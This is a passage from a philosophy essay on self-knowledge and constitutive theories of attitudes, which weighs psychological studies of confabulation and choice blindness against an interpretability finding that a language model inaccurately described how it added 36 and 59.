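An inner-sense theorist can accept all this and say that inner sense supplies the knowledge that critical reasoning needs, and that a person who lost it would lose much of their rationality too. Self-blindness would then be impossible on her theory as well, because a self-blind person would have to be both rational and comprehensively irrational.

### From impossibility to constitution

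Parrott grants for the sake of argument that self-blindness is impossible, but denies that this counts against the view that attitudes are distinct from beliefs about them. Two properties can be independent even if things of a certain kind cannot have one without the other. Being grey is independent of being an animal, since some stones are grey, but an elephant cannot be grey without being an animal. This is because of what elephants are, not because of what grey is. Similarly, the nature of rationality, rather than the nature of belief, may explain why a rational subject cannot lack first-person access to her beliefs.

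He gives the example of a woman who notices that she keeps checking her locks and glancing over her shoulder in the street, and infers that she believes her neighbourhood is unsafe. Her habits are good evidence that she has this belief, but they are no evidence that it is true, and she might have no good reason for it. A rational person can learn of a belief in this way now and then. But if she learned of all her beliefs this way, she would not be treating them as a rational person does, as depending on whether there are good reasons for them. So a rational person must have some other access to her beliefs.

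Parrott concludes that a rational subject is necessarily disposed to believe that she has the attitudes she in fact has. Tiredness or distraction can keep a disposition from operating, which gives a simple causal explanation of why people are sometimes ignorant of or wrong about their own attitudes. Constitutive theorists can explain such cases too, but they need extra assumptions, such as Shoemaker's appeal to contradictory beliefs. The Notre Dame guide raises a similar worry about concepts, which is that perhaps nobody counts as having the concept of belief unless she can tell what she believes. In that case George could not be self-blind, but the reason would be that he has the concept.

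One possible reply comes from Boyle, who has criticised "additive" theories of rationality, which treat rationality as something added to attitudes that would be much the same without it. If a rational creature's beliefs are different in kind from those of nonrational creatures, then whatever follows from her rationality may follow from the nature of her beliefs after all. Parrott admits that his view may be additive and that Boyle's objections could apply to it, but he does not answer them.

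Cox defends the constitutive view differently. He agrees with its critics that a necessary connection doesn't establish a constitutive one, and he blames the phrase "fully rational", crediting Kind with the essentials of the point. The phrase can mean that a person actually conforms to every principle of rationality. One such principle plausibly requires that if she has an attitude and is interested in whether she has it, she believes that she does. A fully rational person must then have the second-order belief, but only in the way that someone who fully obeys the law must have paid her taxes. Her obedience includes the payment but isn't part of what makes it up. Alternatively, "fully rational" can mean that a person is disposed to conform to the principles. Then the connection isn't strictly necessary, because even with every obstacle removed, only the laws of nature ensure that a disposition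 shows itself.

Cox thinks a better argument starts from how beliefs come and go. When a rational person comes to believe that it is about to rain, and is interested in whether she believes it, she comes to believe that she does. When she stops believing that it is about to rain, this second-order belief disappears too. One explanation is that the first-order belief causes a separate second-order belief, which continues to depend on it. But causal links sometimes break, so one would expect a few cases in which a person still thinks she believes it is about to rain after she has stopped believing it. Cox says that nobody has observed such cases. If a single state plays the role of both beliefs, as he proposes, they could not occur.

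That observation is open to dispute. Parrott notes that, on the common-sense picture of self-deception, a person wrongly believes she has an attitude she lacks. That looks very much like a stray. One can redescribe every such case as a pair of contradictory beliefs, but then strays are absent partly because of the redescription.

Cox treats both explanations as empirical hypotheses that a sufficiently advanced cognitive science could in principle decide between. This complicates the idea that findings about mechanisms cannot bear on a theory of attitudes. Even if a constitutive theory doesn't promise people knowledge of their own mechanisms, a discovery about those mechanisms could refute it by showing two separate, causally linked states where the theory requires one. The tracing of 36 + 59 did not show this, because the researchers did not look for a state of believing that one believes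 the answer is 95.

### Which states each theory covers

Shoemaker's version has the widest scope, and its support varies with the kind of mental state. Some sentences about desires and intentions resemble Moore's paradox, such as "Please close the window, but I don't want you to", and George could avoid those as well. For pain, Shoemaker argues instead that a self-blind man would have pains that hurt but did not hurt him, which Shoemaker dismisses as nonsense. The MIT notes express less certainty, and point out that doctors call a certain disease "insensitivity to pain" rather than "painlessness".

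The argument about perceptual experience is even weaker. Shoemaker describes someone who usually judges colours correctly but has no access to how things look to her. If she faced a wall without knowing whether the light on it was red, she could not say what colour the wall looked. According to the Notre Dame guide, this shows that others could detect her self-blindness, but not that self-blindness is impossible.

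Shoemaker also discusses mechanisms. As a functionalist, he takes a mental state to be whatever state plays a certain causal role. The belief that it is raining, for example, is caused by the sight of rain and causes people to fetch umbrellas. He calls the physical state that plays the role its core realization. The total realization also includes the surrounding facts that enable the state to play that role, such as how it is connected to the eyes. He suggests that a belief and the belief that one has it may share a core realization, while the second-order belief has the larger total realization. A child might have the physical state that makes up the belief that it is raining. As she acquires the concept of belief, the same state could come to play the role of believing that she believes it. Shoemaker uses these mechanisms to explain how people know their beliefs, but his explanation doesn't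 require people to know about the mechanisms.

Coliva's thesis is narrower, since according to Parrott she restricts it to attitudes she calls commitments, which include ordinary beliefs and desires. Ignorance or error about other kinds of state therefore doesn't count against it. The title of her 2012 paper, *One Variety of Self-Knowledge*, also limits the subject to one kind of self-knowledge, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists her among the pluralists, who think that people have several first-person ways of knowing their minds.

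Crispin Wright's theory is constitutive in another sense. It concerns avowals, the statements in which people express their own mental states, and the authority others grant those statements. In ordinary circumstances, someone who answers "I believe that it's raining" with "No, you don't" has misunderstood how people talk about their minds. Wright takes it as basic that people have the attitudes they believe they have, and he offers no deeper account of what connects an attitude to the belief about it. He therefore need not deny that the two are distinct, and Parrott notes his concession that the label "constitutive" may mislead. Finding two separate states with a causal link between them would refute Cox's hypothesis but not Wright's position.

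Richard Moran and Boyle ground self-knowledge in rational agency. Moran takes his beliefs to be "answerable to my sense of reasons and justification", and he treats questions about what he believes as ones to settle by deliberating. In Gareth Evans's example, someone who wants to know whether she believes there will be a third world war should think about the likelihood of war, not search her mind. Critics object that deliberating may give her a new belief instead of revealing the one she had. On Moran's account, people know their attitudes without observation because attitudes express the rational, active side of their nature, unlike itches, which people simply undergo.

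Boyle is a constitutive theorist because he claims that an attitude and the belief about it are identical. Moran's account is related to constitutive theories but isn't clearly one of them, because it is compatible with constitution and with its denial. Cox thinks it leaves room for constitution, while Parrott draws on it for a theory in which the attitude and the belief are distinct.

Bilgrami states the scope of his theory most exactly. He limits his book to intentional states such as beliefs and desires, and argues that both words are ambiguous. A desire to smoke may be an urge, which is a disposition, or a commitment, which is something the person thinks she ought to do. Beliefs divide in the same way. Someone committed to there being a table in front of her ought to believe that she will hurt herself if she runs into it, whether or not she has drawn that conclusion. People can fail to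 live up to a commitment, even often, and still have it. A disposition, however, is a causal tendency, and its existence is in doubt if the person never acts on it in suitable conditions.

For Bilgrami, A holds only of commitments. Suppose a woman says she believes her health is fine, although her friends can see that she is very anxious about it. On his view she does believe this, but she also believes, without being aware of it, that she may be ill. She is sincere if she is ready to accept criticism when she notices that she isn't living up to the belief she avows, and to try to do better. That readiness is also what it takes to have the commitment, so she cannot sincerely avow a commitment that she lacks. The argument secures her authority only over what she is committed to, and she may still be quite wrong about what is driving her behaviour.

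T covers commitments too, since nobody can try to live up to a commitment without knowing she has it. It also covers dispositions tied to conduct that others could justifiably resent or blame, a condition Bilgrami adapts from P. F. Strawson's work on freedom and resentment. He argues that others can justifiably blame a person only for what she does knowingly. Krista Lawlor, reviewing his book, objected that when a self-deceived person hurts someone out of spite, people blame her for the spite as well as for her ignorance. Bilgrami answers that they do, but without justification.

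T is also the closest he comes to promising knowledge of how a conclusion came about. In its full form, it covers any intentional state that is part of the rationalization of an action or conclusion for which others could justifiably blame the person. By a rationalization he means the attitudes that make sense of the action or conclusion. If a manager accuses a clerk of theft because she believes that he had the only key, then she must know that she believes this. She need not know what went on in her brain as she reached her conclusion, because T applies only to intentional states.

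## People who know what they think but not why

Some psychologists think people know as little about what produces their ordinary choices as about what goes on in their brains. If so, rational people often give false explanations like the model's, and this was a problem for constitutive theories long before language models existed.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study presented to shoppers as a consumer survey. The researchers showed 52 people four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked which pair was of the best quality. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned the stockings' position when asked for reasons. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance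 at the interviewer.

The researchers found this effect by accident, after failing to influence people's choices with the smell of the garments. They are not sure what caused it. Shoppers may be in the habit of holding off on the first things they see, which would favour whatever they look at last.

In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled how often they gave the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. People also named causes that had no effect. Those who watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall rated it no lower than other people did, but 55% of them said the noise had lowered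 at least one of their ratings.

According to Nisbett and Wilson, someone who explains a preference is usually judging what would plausibly cause it, using her culture's shared ideas about causes, rather than remembering how it arose. She might cite a stocking's knit but not its place on a table, because only the knit seems a plausible reason for liking it. Similarly, a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people may only have asked himself why people enjoy parties, and then checked that his worst enemies weren't there.

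If this is right, an outsider who knows the same causal theories should explain people's judgements as well as they do. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with women who read a job applicant's file and then judged the applicant. The researchers varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee during her interview. The readers then said how each fact had influenced them. Observers, who saw no file, said how each fact would influence them. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

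| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' reports and observers' predictions | Readers' reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable she is | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| How intelligent she is | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were accurate only about intelligence, where the culture has clear rules about what should count. The observers were just as accurate about it, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people's reports of what influenced them show awareness only if they are more accurate than those of observers who have only a general description of the case.

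The experiment is weaker evidence about individuals than the figures suggest. Each correlation compares group averages across only five facts. The true effects are differences between groups that read different files, so nobody could measure what had influenced any one woman. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) criticises Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research as selective and argues that participants may have responded to cues about what the researchers expected.

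Nisbett and Wilson concede that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that they deliberately chose situations in which they thought people would be wrong. They also say their studies show that whatever access people have to their mental processes does not make their reports reliable, even seconds or minutes later, but don't show that people could never report those processes accurately.

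### Contents and processes

Nisbett and Wilson accept that a person knows what she is attending to and currently sensing, and that she knows her emotions, evaluations and plans better than an observer does. They call these mental contents and contrast them with the processes that produce them. In the stocking study, a shopper knows that she thinks the pair on the right is best, but not what made her think so. This contrast is close to the attitude restriction, although Nisbett and Wilson drew it for psychological reasons, not to defend a constitutive theory.

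They also explain why people confuse the two. An acquaintance of theirs, asked how he had remembered his mother's maiden name, said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. That was an intermediate result, a content of his thinking, and it doesn't explain how he remembered his uncle's surname. Someone who adds 36 and 59 in her head by the schoolbook algorithm can likewise report that she got 15 and carried the 1, because she had those thoughts. But she probably can't say how she got 15 from 6 and 9.

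Some of the evidence in the same paper fits the contrast less well. In one experiment, people agreed to repeat a task that involved painful electric shocks. Those given a poor reason for repeating it learned faster and had weaker skin responses than those given a good reason, as if the shocks hurt them less. Yet they did not report significantly less pain. Nisbett and Wilson infer that people sometimes can't report even their own evaluations, which are contents. But these people may have had no new evaluation to report, and something else may have changed their responses.

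In another experiment, students wrote essays against their own opinions and came to agree with what they had written. When the researchers asked them what they had thought a week earlier, the students gave their new opinions. They could say what they now believed, but didn't notice that they had changed their minds.

### Arguing for the opposite view

In choice blindness experiments, researchers give people false information about choices they have just made. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first such experiment. Participants picked the more attractive of two faces, then explained their choice while holding the photograph. In three of fifteen trials, the researchers used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. Participants failed to notice 87% of the swaps at the time, and some of them justified their choice by citing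 features that only the rejected face had.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, did something similar with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate twelve statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some participants rated general principles and others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. The researchers had stuck a slip of paper over part of the first page. When participants turned the page, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed versions of some statements. Someone who had agreed that surveillance ought to be forbidden now seemed to have agreed that it ought to be permitted.

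The researchers then asked participants to read out some of their answers, including two altered ones, and explain them. At least one altered answer was accepted by 69% of participants. Three raters who did not know the original answers judged transcripts of the explanations. They unanimously judged that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. People with stronger opinions were more likely to notice a change, but participants still missed 31.4% of the reversals when they had marked 1 or 9.

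These participants seem to have been wrong about what they believed, whereas the shoppers were apparently wrong only about why they preferred a pair of stockings. The study therefore threatens constitutive theories more directly, especially authority, the claim that a rational person who takes herself to believe something does believe it.

How serious the threat is depends on what happened to the original belief. Suppose Elin marks 9 for forbidding surveillance and says a few minutes later that she thinks it should be permitted.

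- If she still believes that it should be forbidden, she is wrong about her present belief. Shoemaker could reply that she now holds both beliefs, but then she is unaware of one of them.
- If reading the altered statement changed her mind, she is right about her present belief and wrong about her past one. Authority survives, since it says nothing about memory.
- If she had no settled view, her first answer was wrong or insincere, or else a mark on a scale doesn't amount to saying what one believes.

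Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that the attitudes were never real, since that would mean that half the Swedish population had no articulated views on the most visible moral issues of the day. They also suggest that the new opinions might have lasted if they hadn't explained the trick afterwards. A follow-up a month later, with the trick still unexplained, could show whether they do. Without that follow-up, we can't tell from the experiment which of these things happened to Elin.

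A constitutive theorist might say that Elin trusted the form. Her own marks are normally good evidence of what she thinks, and Cox sets aside beliefs about oneself that rest on inference. That may explain why she accepted the altered answer, but not why she then argued for it. Her arguments were about surveillance, and if she had still been against surveillance, reconsidering the question should have made her hesitate.

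### What people act on

Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, thinks that psychologists have misunderstood what people report when they explain themselves. A motivating reason, which Sandis calls an "agential reason", is a consideration in light of which someone believes or acts. He takes such reasons to be supposed facts about the world, such as that a particular rum is good. An advertisement showing happy people on a yacht may make someone believe that the rum is good. The advertisement then helps explain why she buys the rum, but it isn't the consideration she acts on.

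In another of Sandis's examples, Frank gives a job to Arno rather than Maureen because he believes that Arno types faster. But Maureen types at least as fast, and Frank's belief comes from a bias against women that he doesn't know he has. Sandis holds that Frank is right about his reason for choosing Arno, even though he is mistaken that Arno types faster. The bias explains why Frank has the belief, but Frank did not weigh the bias as a point in Arno's favour. If this is also true of the recruiter who preferred Tim to Arya, he too correctly described what he acted on.

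Sandis applies the same analysis to the stockings. On his reading, a pair's position made it seem smoother or better made, and people chose it for that supposed quality. They were wrong about the stockings but correctly reported their reasons for choosing them. Sandis says that Nisbett and Wilson confused a question about reasons with a question about causes when they asked why people had chosen a pair, and that the shoppers answered the question about reasons.

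Since the pairs were identical, there was no difference in quality to act on. This does not refute Sandis, because people can act on false beliefs. Someone may run for a train that has already left. But it does make his reading harder to confirm. If one pair really had been sheerer, a shopper could have seen that before choosing. As it was, something else had to make her think so, and it may have been the interviewer's question. Her answer fits at least two histories:

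position → "this pair is sheerer" → choice

position → choice → question → "this pair is sheerer"

She is right about her reason in the first history and makes it up afterwards in the second, but her words could be exactly the same in both. Sandis claims that features such as packaging and position have their effects because they alter people's beliefs about their reasons. The stocking study can't support that claim, because it doesn't report what people thought of each pair's sheerness before they chose. The habit of holding off until the last item would also fit the second history.

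Researchers could test this by convincing some shoppers beforehand that all the pairs were equally sheer. If these shoppers still favoured the right-hand pair, and other shoppers explained the same choice by sheerness, the belief about sheerness probably wasn't needed to produce the choice.

Choice blindness makes the second history more credible, because the reasons people give for a choice they never made can't be the ones they acted on. Sandis accepts that people confabulate in such cases, but suggests that they may have had no reason for the original choice and wrongly assumed they must have had one. This is plausible for a quick choice between two faces, but less so for a strong opinion about surveillance, which the person probably had reasons for.

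Whichever history is true, the shopper knows that she thinks the right-hand pair is best. She may not know her motivating reason, and a defender of the attitude restriction has to decide whether the thesis covers motivating reasons too.

### How adults explain their sums

When adults add two small numbers, such as 3 and 2, the answer usually seems to come to them at once. Most researchers accept that they retrieve it from memory. *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* explains that young children count to solve such sums, but after the age of ten most children report remembering the answers. The usual explanation is that they have memorized them through years of practice.

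Catherine Thevenot, Pierre Barrouillet and their colleagues propose that adults may still count, moving along something like a mental number line so quickly that they notice only the result. In *On the problem-size effect in small additions*, Barrouillet and Thevenot (2013) timed 91 adults on sums of numbers from 1 to 4. Response times rose steadily with the size of both numbers, as one would expect if people counted. In *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving*, Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016) ask when people use such procedures and why the procedures are mistaken for retrieval.

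Chen and Campbell, two psychologists who reviewed this evidence in 2018, concluded that it gives no good reason to abandon the retrieval theory. Retrieval, too, can take longer for larger sums if stored answers interfere with one another. They also denied that the times show a break at 4, above which the counting theory says fast counting stops. Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting*, reply that the break disappears only if sums that total 9 or 10 are left out. In the disputed data, the time for adding 1 to another number rose by 28 milliseconds per step for the smallest problems but by only 7 for larger ones. Among sums that totalled 7 to 10 and involved a number above 4, larger totals took no longer. Chen and Campbell had reasons for leaving out some sums, such as the known ease of those that total 10, so the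 dispute depends partly on which exclusions are justified.

Participants' own reports can't settle whether they remembered an answer or counted quickly. If fast counting feels like remembering, people will say that they remembered. Asking people how they solved a problem is still useful for finding slow, deliberate strategies, such as counting in one's head. *Telling stories* (Kirk and Ashcraft, 2001), a paper on verbal reports in arithmetic, refers in its subtitle to the "perils and promise" of using them.

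If Thevenot and Barrouillet are right, many adults are wrong about how they do very simple sums. Their mistake is to leave out a procedure they used, whereas the model described one it probably didn't use. An adult who says "it just came to me" may also be describing her experience correctly, even if she counted.

### What people know about their choices

Nisbett and Wilson's pessimism doesn't extend to every kind of choice. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, gave each participant 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size or the quality of its kitchen. In the standard model of such choices, a person gives every option a value

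V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

and chooses the option with the higher value. Each x says how well the option does on one attribute, and each w says how much weight the person gives that attribute. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75, the kitchen 0.20 and everything else 0. A home that scores 0.9 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen is worth 0.695 to her. One that scores 0.4 and 0.9 is worth 0.48, so she takes the larger home.

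People often simplify this by deciding on a single attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute they consider, or noting only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much. The researchers worked out each person's weights and method from their choices and compared them with what the person said afterwards. The average correlation between reported and calculated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies with homes, and 0.57 in the study with films. For homes, 147 decision scientists predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average.

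Participants were less accurate about their method. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported exactly which shortcuts they had and hadn't used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

To test whether an outsider could do as well, Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers did fairly well, but the people who had made the choices did better. Their average correlations for weights were higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, and they were also better at naming their method. This meets Nisbett and Wilson's standard for awareness, which is that people should report more accurately than observers.

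The conditions favoured accurate reports, since participants saw the attributes in a table and were instructed to pay attention to how they chose. About half of those choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, although accuracy was still high when such participants were excluded (0.75 and 0.82 for homes, and 0.52 for films). Morris and colleagues say the advantage over observers may come from what people already knew about themselves, though they think introspection is more likely. They also doubt that people have access to lower-level details of how the mind carries out a choice.

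A weight is also closely related to an attitude. If size has a large weight in someone's choices, she probably cares a great deal about size, and she may know this the same way she knows her other desires. The method she uses to choose is more clearly a process, and people reported their methods less accurately than their weights. They still reported them more accurately than observers did, so people can know something about their mental processes as well as their mental contents.

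### The shopper and the model

On Nisbett and Wilson's account, shoppers explain their preferences with theories that they share with everyone else. Similarly, on Lindsey and colleagues' account, Claude 3.5 Haiku explains addition as people do in its training text. Someone who had never seen the circuit could predict that the model would say it carried the 1. So if a self-explanation has to do better than an observer's to be evidence of access, the model's explanation would be no evidence of access to its own computation, even if it had been true.

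The human evidence makes it hard to argue that a constitutive theory fails because of a false explanation alone. If ignorance of causes were enough to refute constitutive theories, the 1977 stocking study would already have refuted them. But a shopper who is wrong about why she chose a pair can still be rational and know which pair she prefers.

But the parallel doesn't establish that the model knows its own attitudes, or that it has any. We credit the shopper with a preference because of many other things she says and does, and nobody doubts that she has beliefs and desires. The critic's fourth premise, that the model is a subject of the relevant kind, is much more contentious. The explanations may also have different origins, since many people who say "I carried the 1" did have that thought as they added.

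The stocking study found an effect across many people, but no one traced how any particular shopper reached her choice. Researchers traced how the model reached its answer, but the evidence includes only one explanation from the model.

The model gave 95 as the sum of 36 and 59, and its explanation also ended at 95. Choice blindness would be a closer parallel if the model had misreported that sum. The argument against constitutive theories from Hall and colleagues' survey would carry over only if the model were wrong about what it believes, and the dialogue doesn't show that.

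## What "I carried the one" claims

The dialogue can show that the model was wrong about an attitude only if the model's reply was about an attitude. A pupil who says that she added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens could mean any of four things.

- On the causal reading, she is saying which steps produced her answer.
- On the judgment reading, she is saying what she thought along the way: first that 6 and 9 make 15, then that 3, 5 and 1 make 9.
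- On the method reading, she is saying which rule she meant to follow, namely the one for column addition.
- On the demonstration reading, she is showing that 95 is correct.

When a pupil works on paper, she is usually right on all of these readings, so nobody needs to ask which she meant. But when the answer is reached some other way, as it was in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one reading can be true while another is false. Judgments and intentions are attitudes, so if the model falsely claimed to have made a judgment or had an intention, a defender of constitutive theories can't reply that the error only concerned mechanism.

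### Causes and demonstrations

The reply is probably false as a claim about causes. The tracing found no carried 1 on the main route to 95 and no step that added 3 and 5. But none of the constitutive theories requires a rational subject to be right about such causes, and McGeer's *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority* (2007) gives a reason why they shouldn't. McGeer borrows from Moran the case of a woman who perceives everything in her own mind without error. This woman might still have no influence over what comes and goes there, and would then know her mind only as a telepath might know someone else's. McGeer concludes that accurate perception is not enough for first-person authority, which people have because they can shape their own attitudes and answer for them. On this view, a model wouldn't gain first-person authority by reading its own circuit perfectly, and misreading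 the circuit doesn't show that it has none.

The reply is true on the demonstration reading. Six and nine make 15, and adding the ten from that 15 to 30 and 50 makes 90, which with the remaining 5 gives 95. A proof that 95 is correct isn't about the person who gives it, so no theory of self-knowledge applies.

The reply is in the first person and the past tense, which seems to count against this reading, but people often use a sentence to do something other than describe what it literally describes. Wright (1998), in *Self-knowledge: the Wittgensteinian Legacy*, mentions "I promise to be on time". The sentence has a content that can be true or false, yet someone who says it is normally making a promise, not describing herself. Similarly, a teacher at the board can say "I added the ones and carried the 1" about a sum she has known by heart for years. The researchers asked "How did you get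 that?", which teachers also ask when they want to see the working. The researchers wanted to know whether the model could describe its own heuristics, but they didn't tell it so in the prompt. They could have then told it that 95 was right and asked whether it had really carried a 1 or had got the answer some other way. If the model had withdrawn the claim, and wasn't merely deferring to the question, its first reply was probably a demonstration.

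A speaker who gives a demonstration may also be making a claim about their reason for believing the answer. Sandis would separate that claim from any claim about causes.

### What the model would have had to judge

On the judgment reading, the model was reporting two judgments, one about the ones and one about the tens. A judgment here is an active attitude, such as taking it to be true, at a particular moment, that 6 and 9 make 15. Nothing in the traced circuit corresponds to the judgment about the tens. The closest match for the judgment about the ones is the lookup feature for 6 and 9, which leads to "ends in 5", not 15. So even if this kind of activity could be a judgment, it would be a different judgment from the one in the reply.

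The tracing started from "95" and worked back to what contributed to it, so it would have missed a judgment that made no difference to the answer. Someone might, for example, get the answer at once and also idly note that 6 and 9 make 15. But the model presented its steps as "resulting in 95", so a judgment of that kind wouldn't make its reply true. The reply is therefore probably false on the judgment reading too, and the attitude restriction doesn't excuse this error.

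People may often make the same kind of mistake. Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, argues that people can introspect perceptions and images, including the words they hear in their heads, but not judgments, decisions or other attitudes. They learn about those by interpreting themselves, with the same abilities they use to work out what other people think. They interpret themselves so quickly and unconsciously that the result seems like direct knowledge. A pupil who hears "carry the one" in her head is directly aware of the words, but she has to interpret them to conclude that she has decided to carry.

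Carruthers gives the example of a patient whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of his brain. When experimenters showed the word "Walk!" to the right half only, he got up and began to leave. They asked him why, and he said he was going to get a Coke. The left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, had not received the instruction. On this account, the patient not only misidentified a cause but also credited himself with an intention he didn't have, and it seemed to him that he simply knew he had it.

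In a commentary published with the article, Brian Fiala and Shaun Nichols objected that people who confabulate typically show little confidence in what they say, unlike people who report what they are thinking at that moment. If the patient was only guessing that he wanted a Coke, he may not have believed it, and his case wouldn't be a counterexample to authority, the claim that a rational person who believes she has an attitude does have it.

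Wright's discussion of Jane Austen's *Emma* suggests a different objection. Emma hears that her friend Harriet loves Mr Knightley. Surprised by how much this upsets her, she realises that she wants him to marry nobody but herself. She works this out from evidence and could be wrong. But part of her evidence is that the thought that he might return Harriet's love disturbs her, and she knows this without interpreting anything. Wright concludes that self-interpretation can't be the basic way we know our attitudes, because it typically starts from attitudes we already know about.

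Carruthers could reply that interpretation starts from feelings, images and inner speech. The dispute is then about whether Emma's being disturbed *by that thought* is just a feeling or already an attitude. If he is right, a person's belief about her attitude always comes from a separate act of interpretation, which is a problem for constitutive theories whatever the model's reply meant.

### Which rule it meant to follow

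Wright (2012) distinguishes the question of how someone can tell which rule she followed from the question of how she can tell what a rule she already grasps requires in a particular case. On the method reading, the model was answering the first question.

That question is harder than it looks. Wright (2007) observes in *Rule-Following Without Reasons* that a rule can guide someone only if there is a fact about which rule she intends to follow. Yet everything she has said, thought and done so far may fit many rules that would give different results in new cases. Methods of addition are even harder to tell apart by their results, since sound methods agree on every sum. A pupil who answers 95 for 36 + 59 may have added in columns, counted up from 59, or moved 1 from the 36 to the 59 and added 35 to 60.

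Wright's solution is that people follow rules by forming intentions to keep to certain patterns and then acting on them. Boghossian (2012) calls this Wright's Intention View in *Blind Rule-Following*. Wright also holds that people have special authority about their intentions. So the pupil knows that she is adding in columns as she knows her other intentions, without having to watch her pencil. A constitutive thesis about attitudes therefore covers the method reading.

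According to Wright, someone who sincerely says "I have a headache" and understands the words must be right. Her sincere claims about her beliefs and intentions can be wrong even when she understands the words, because self-deception and wishful thinking are possible. Even so, other people should accept those claims unless doing so would make her behaviour harder to understand.

But nobody can lose this authority altogether. If a man has poor colour vision, others may reasonably stop trusting him about colours. But if he is sincere and understands his words, they can't regard him as chronically unreliable about his hopes, beliefs, fears and intentions and still regard him as having attitudes at all. So if a model were always wrong about which rule it meant to follow, Wright could keep his claim about authority by denying that the model had attitudes. That would reject the critic's fourth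 premise, and he would need grounds for it other than the errors themselves.

In some of his work, Wright goes further. According to *Wright on rule-following, response-dependence, & self-knowledge*, a set of notes on his view, he thinks nobody could explain self-knowledge if facts about a person's mental states were wholly independent of what that person thinks about them. He proposes that a person's judgment about what she intends helps determine what she intends, and that the judgment stands unless there is strong evidence against it, such as signs of self-deception.

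Did the model follow the rule for column addition? Boghossian distinguishes following a rule from conforming to it. Suppose someone has a rule of answering emails as soon as they arrive. If she answers one at once on a whim, she conforms to the rule without following it. She also isn't following it if a scientist has programmed her brain to answer every email in a zombie-like way. To follow the rule, she must accept it, and her acceptance must both explain her reply and make sense of it as something she did for a reason. A calculator meets only part of this standard, because its programming for addition explains its answers but it doesn't act for reasons.

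By this test, the model probably did not follow the rule for column addition, since nothing in the traced circuit suggests that the rule explains "95". It more plausibly followed a more general rule, to give the sum of the two numbers. Its training equipped it to do that, and this explains the answer at least as well as a calculator's programming explains its display. On the method reading, then, "I added them" would have been true, but "I added them in columns" was probably false.

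A weaker version of the method reading, on which the statement is only about an intention to add in columns, is harder to assess. Someone can intend to add in columns but think of the answer before she starts. She would be right about her intention, but wrong if she said she had added that way. The published tracing doesn't show whether the model had such an intention, because nobody looked for one.

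Even a pupil who does add in columns can cite the rule to explain why she carried the 1, but probably can't give any rule by which she gets 15 from 6 and 9. Wright explains that she must take some steps without a further rule, because if applying each rule required another, she would need infinitely many. Wittgenstein wrote that when he followed a rule he didn't choose but obeyed "blindly", and Wright applies this to the simplest cases, in which a person responds at once and has no reason to give. Boghossian argues that the most basic kind of rule-following can't consist in having an intention. His objection mostly doesn't apply to column addition, which pupils learn as a set of explicit instructions. But it may apply to "95", which the model produced in one word without writing out any steps. If so, the model had no intended method to report.

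### No judgment to miss

A defender of constitutive theories can argue that if the model never judged that 6 and 9 make 15, and never intended to carry, then it wasn't ignorant of any attitude it had.

Whether the reply works depends on the direction of the constitutive thesis. Leaving time aside, the reply succeeds for transparency, which requires nothing of a model that never made the judgment. But if the model believes it made a judgment that it never made, authority fails, so the missing judgment supports the critic. Someone who defended only transparency could rely on the reply, but Shoemaker, Bilgrami and Wright all defend some form of authority.

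A second reply is that the model's claim is about the past. The model wrote "carried", while the constitutive thesis concerns a person's current attitudes and her current beliefs about them. People can be wrong about what they thought a minute ago, and Wright allows that someone's memory can be so bad that others rightly distrust everything they say from memory.

Constitutive theories are limited to the present because the arguments for them don't extend to the past. Moore's paradox, for example, disappears in the past tense, since "It was raining, but I didn't believe it" is an ordinary thing to say. On McGeer's account, a person who tells others what she intends commits herself to acting accordingly, and she can then do what she said. McGeer calls this "maker's knowledge" because the person helps to make what she says true. A pupil who says "I'm going to add these in columns" can go on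 to do so, but nothing she does now can make it true that she carried a 1 a minute ago.

The patient who said he was going to get a Coke illustrates the difference. If he then went and got one, he may well have formed the intention as he spoke. His only mistake would have been thinking he already had it when he stood up.

There may be nothing wrong with the model's present attitudes either. If it has beliefs, it presumably believes that 6 and 9 make 15 and would say so if asked. On the judgment reading, its mistake was to judge that it had used this belief as a step towards 95.

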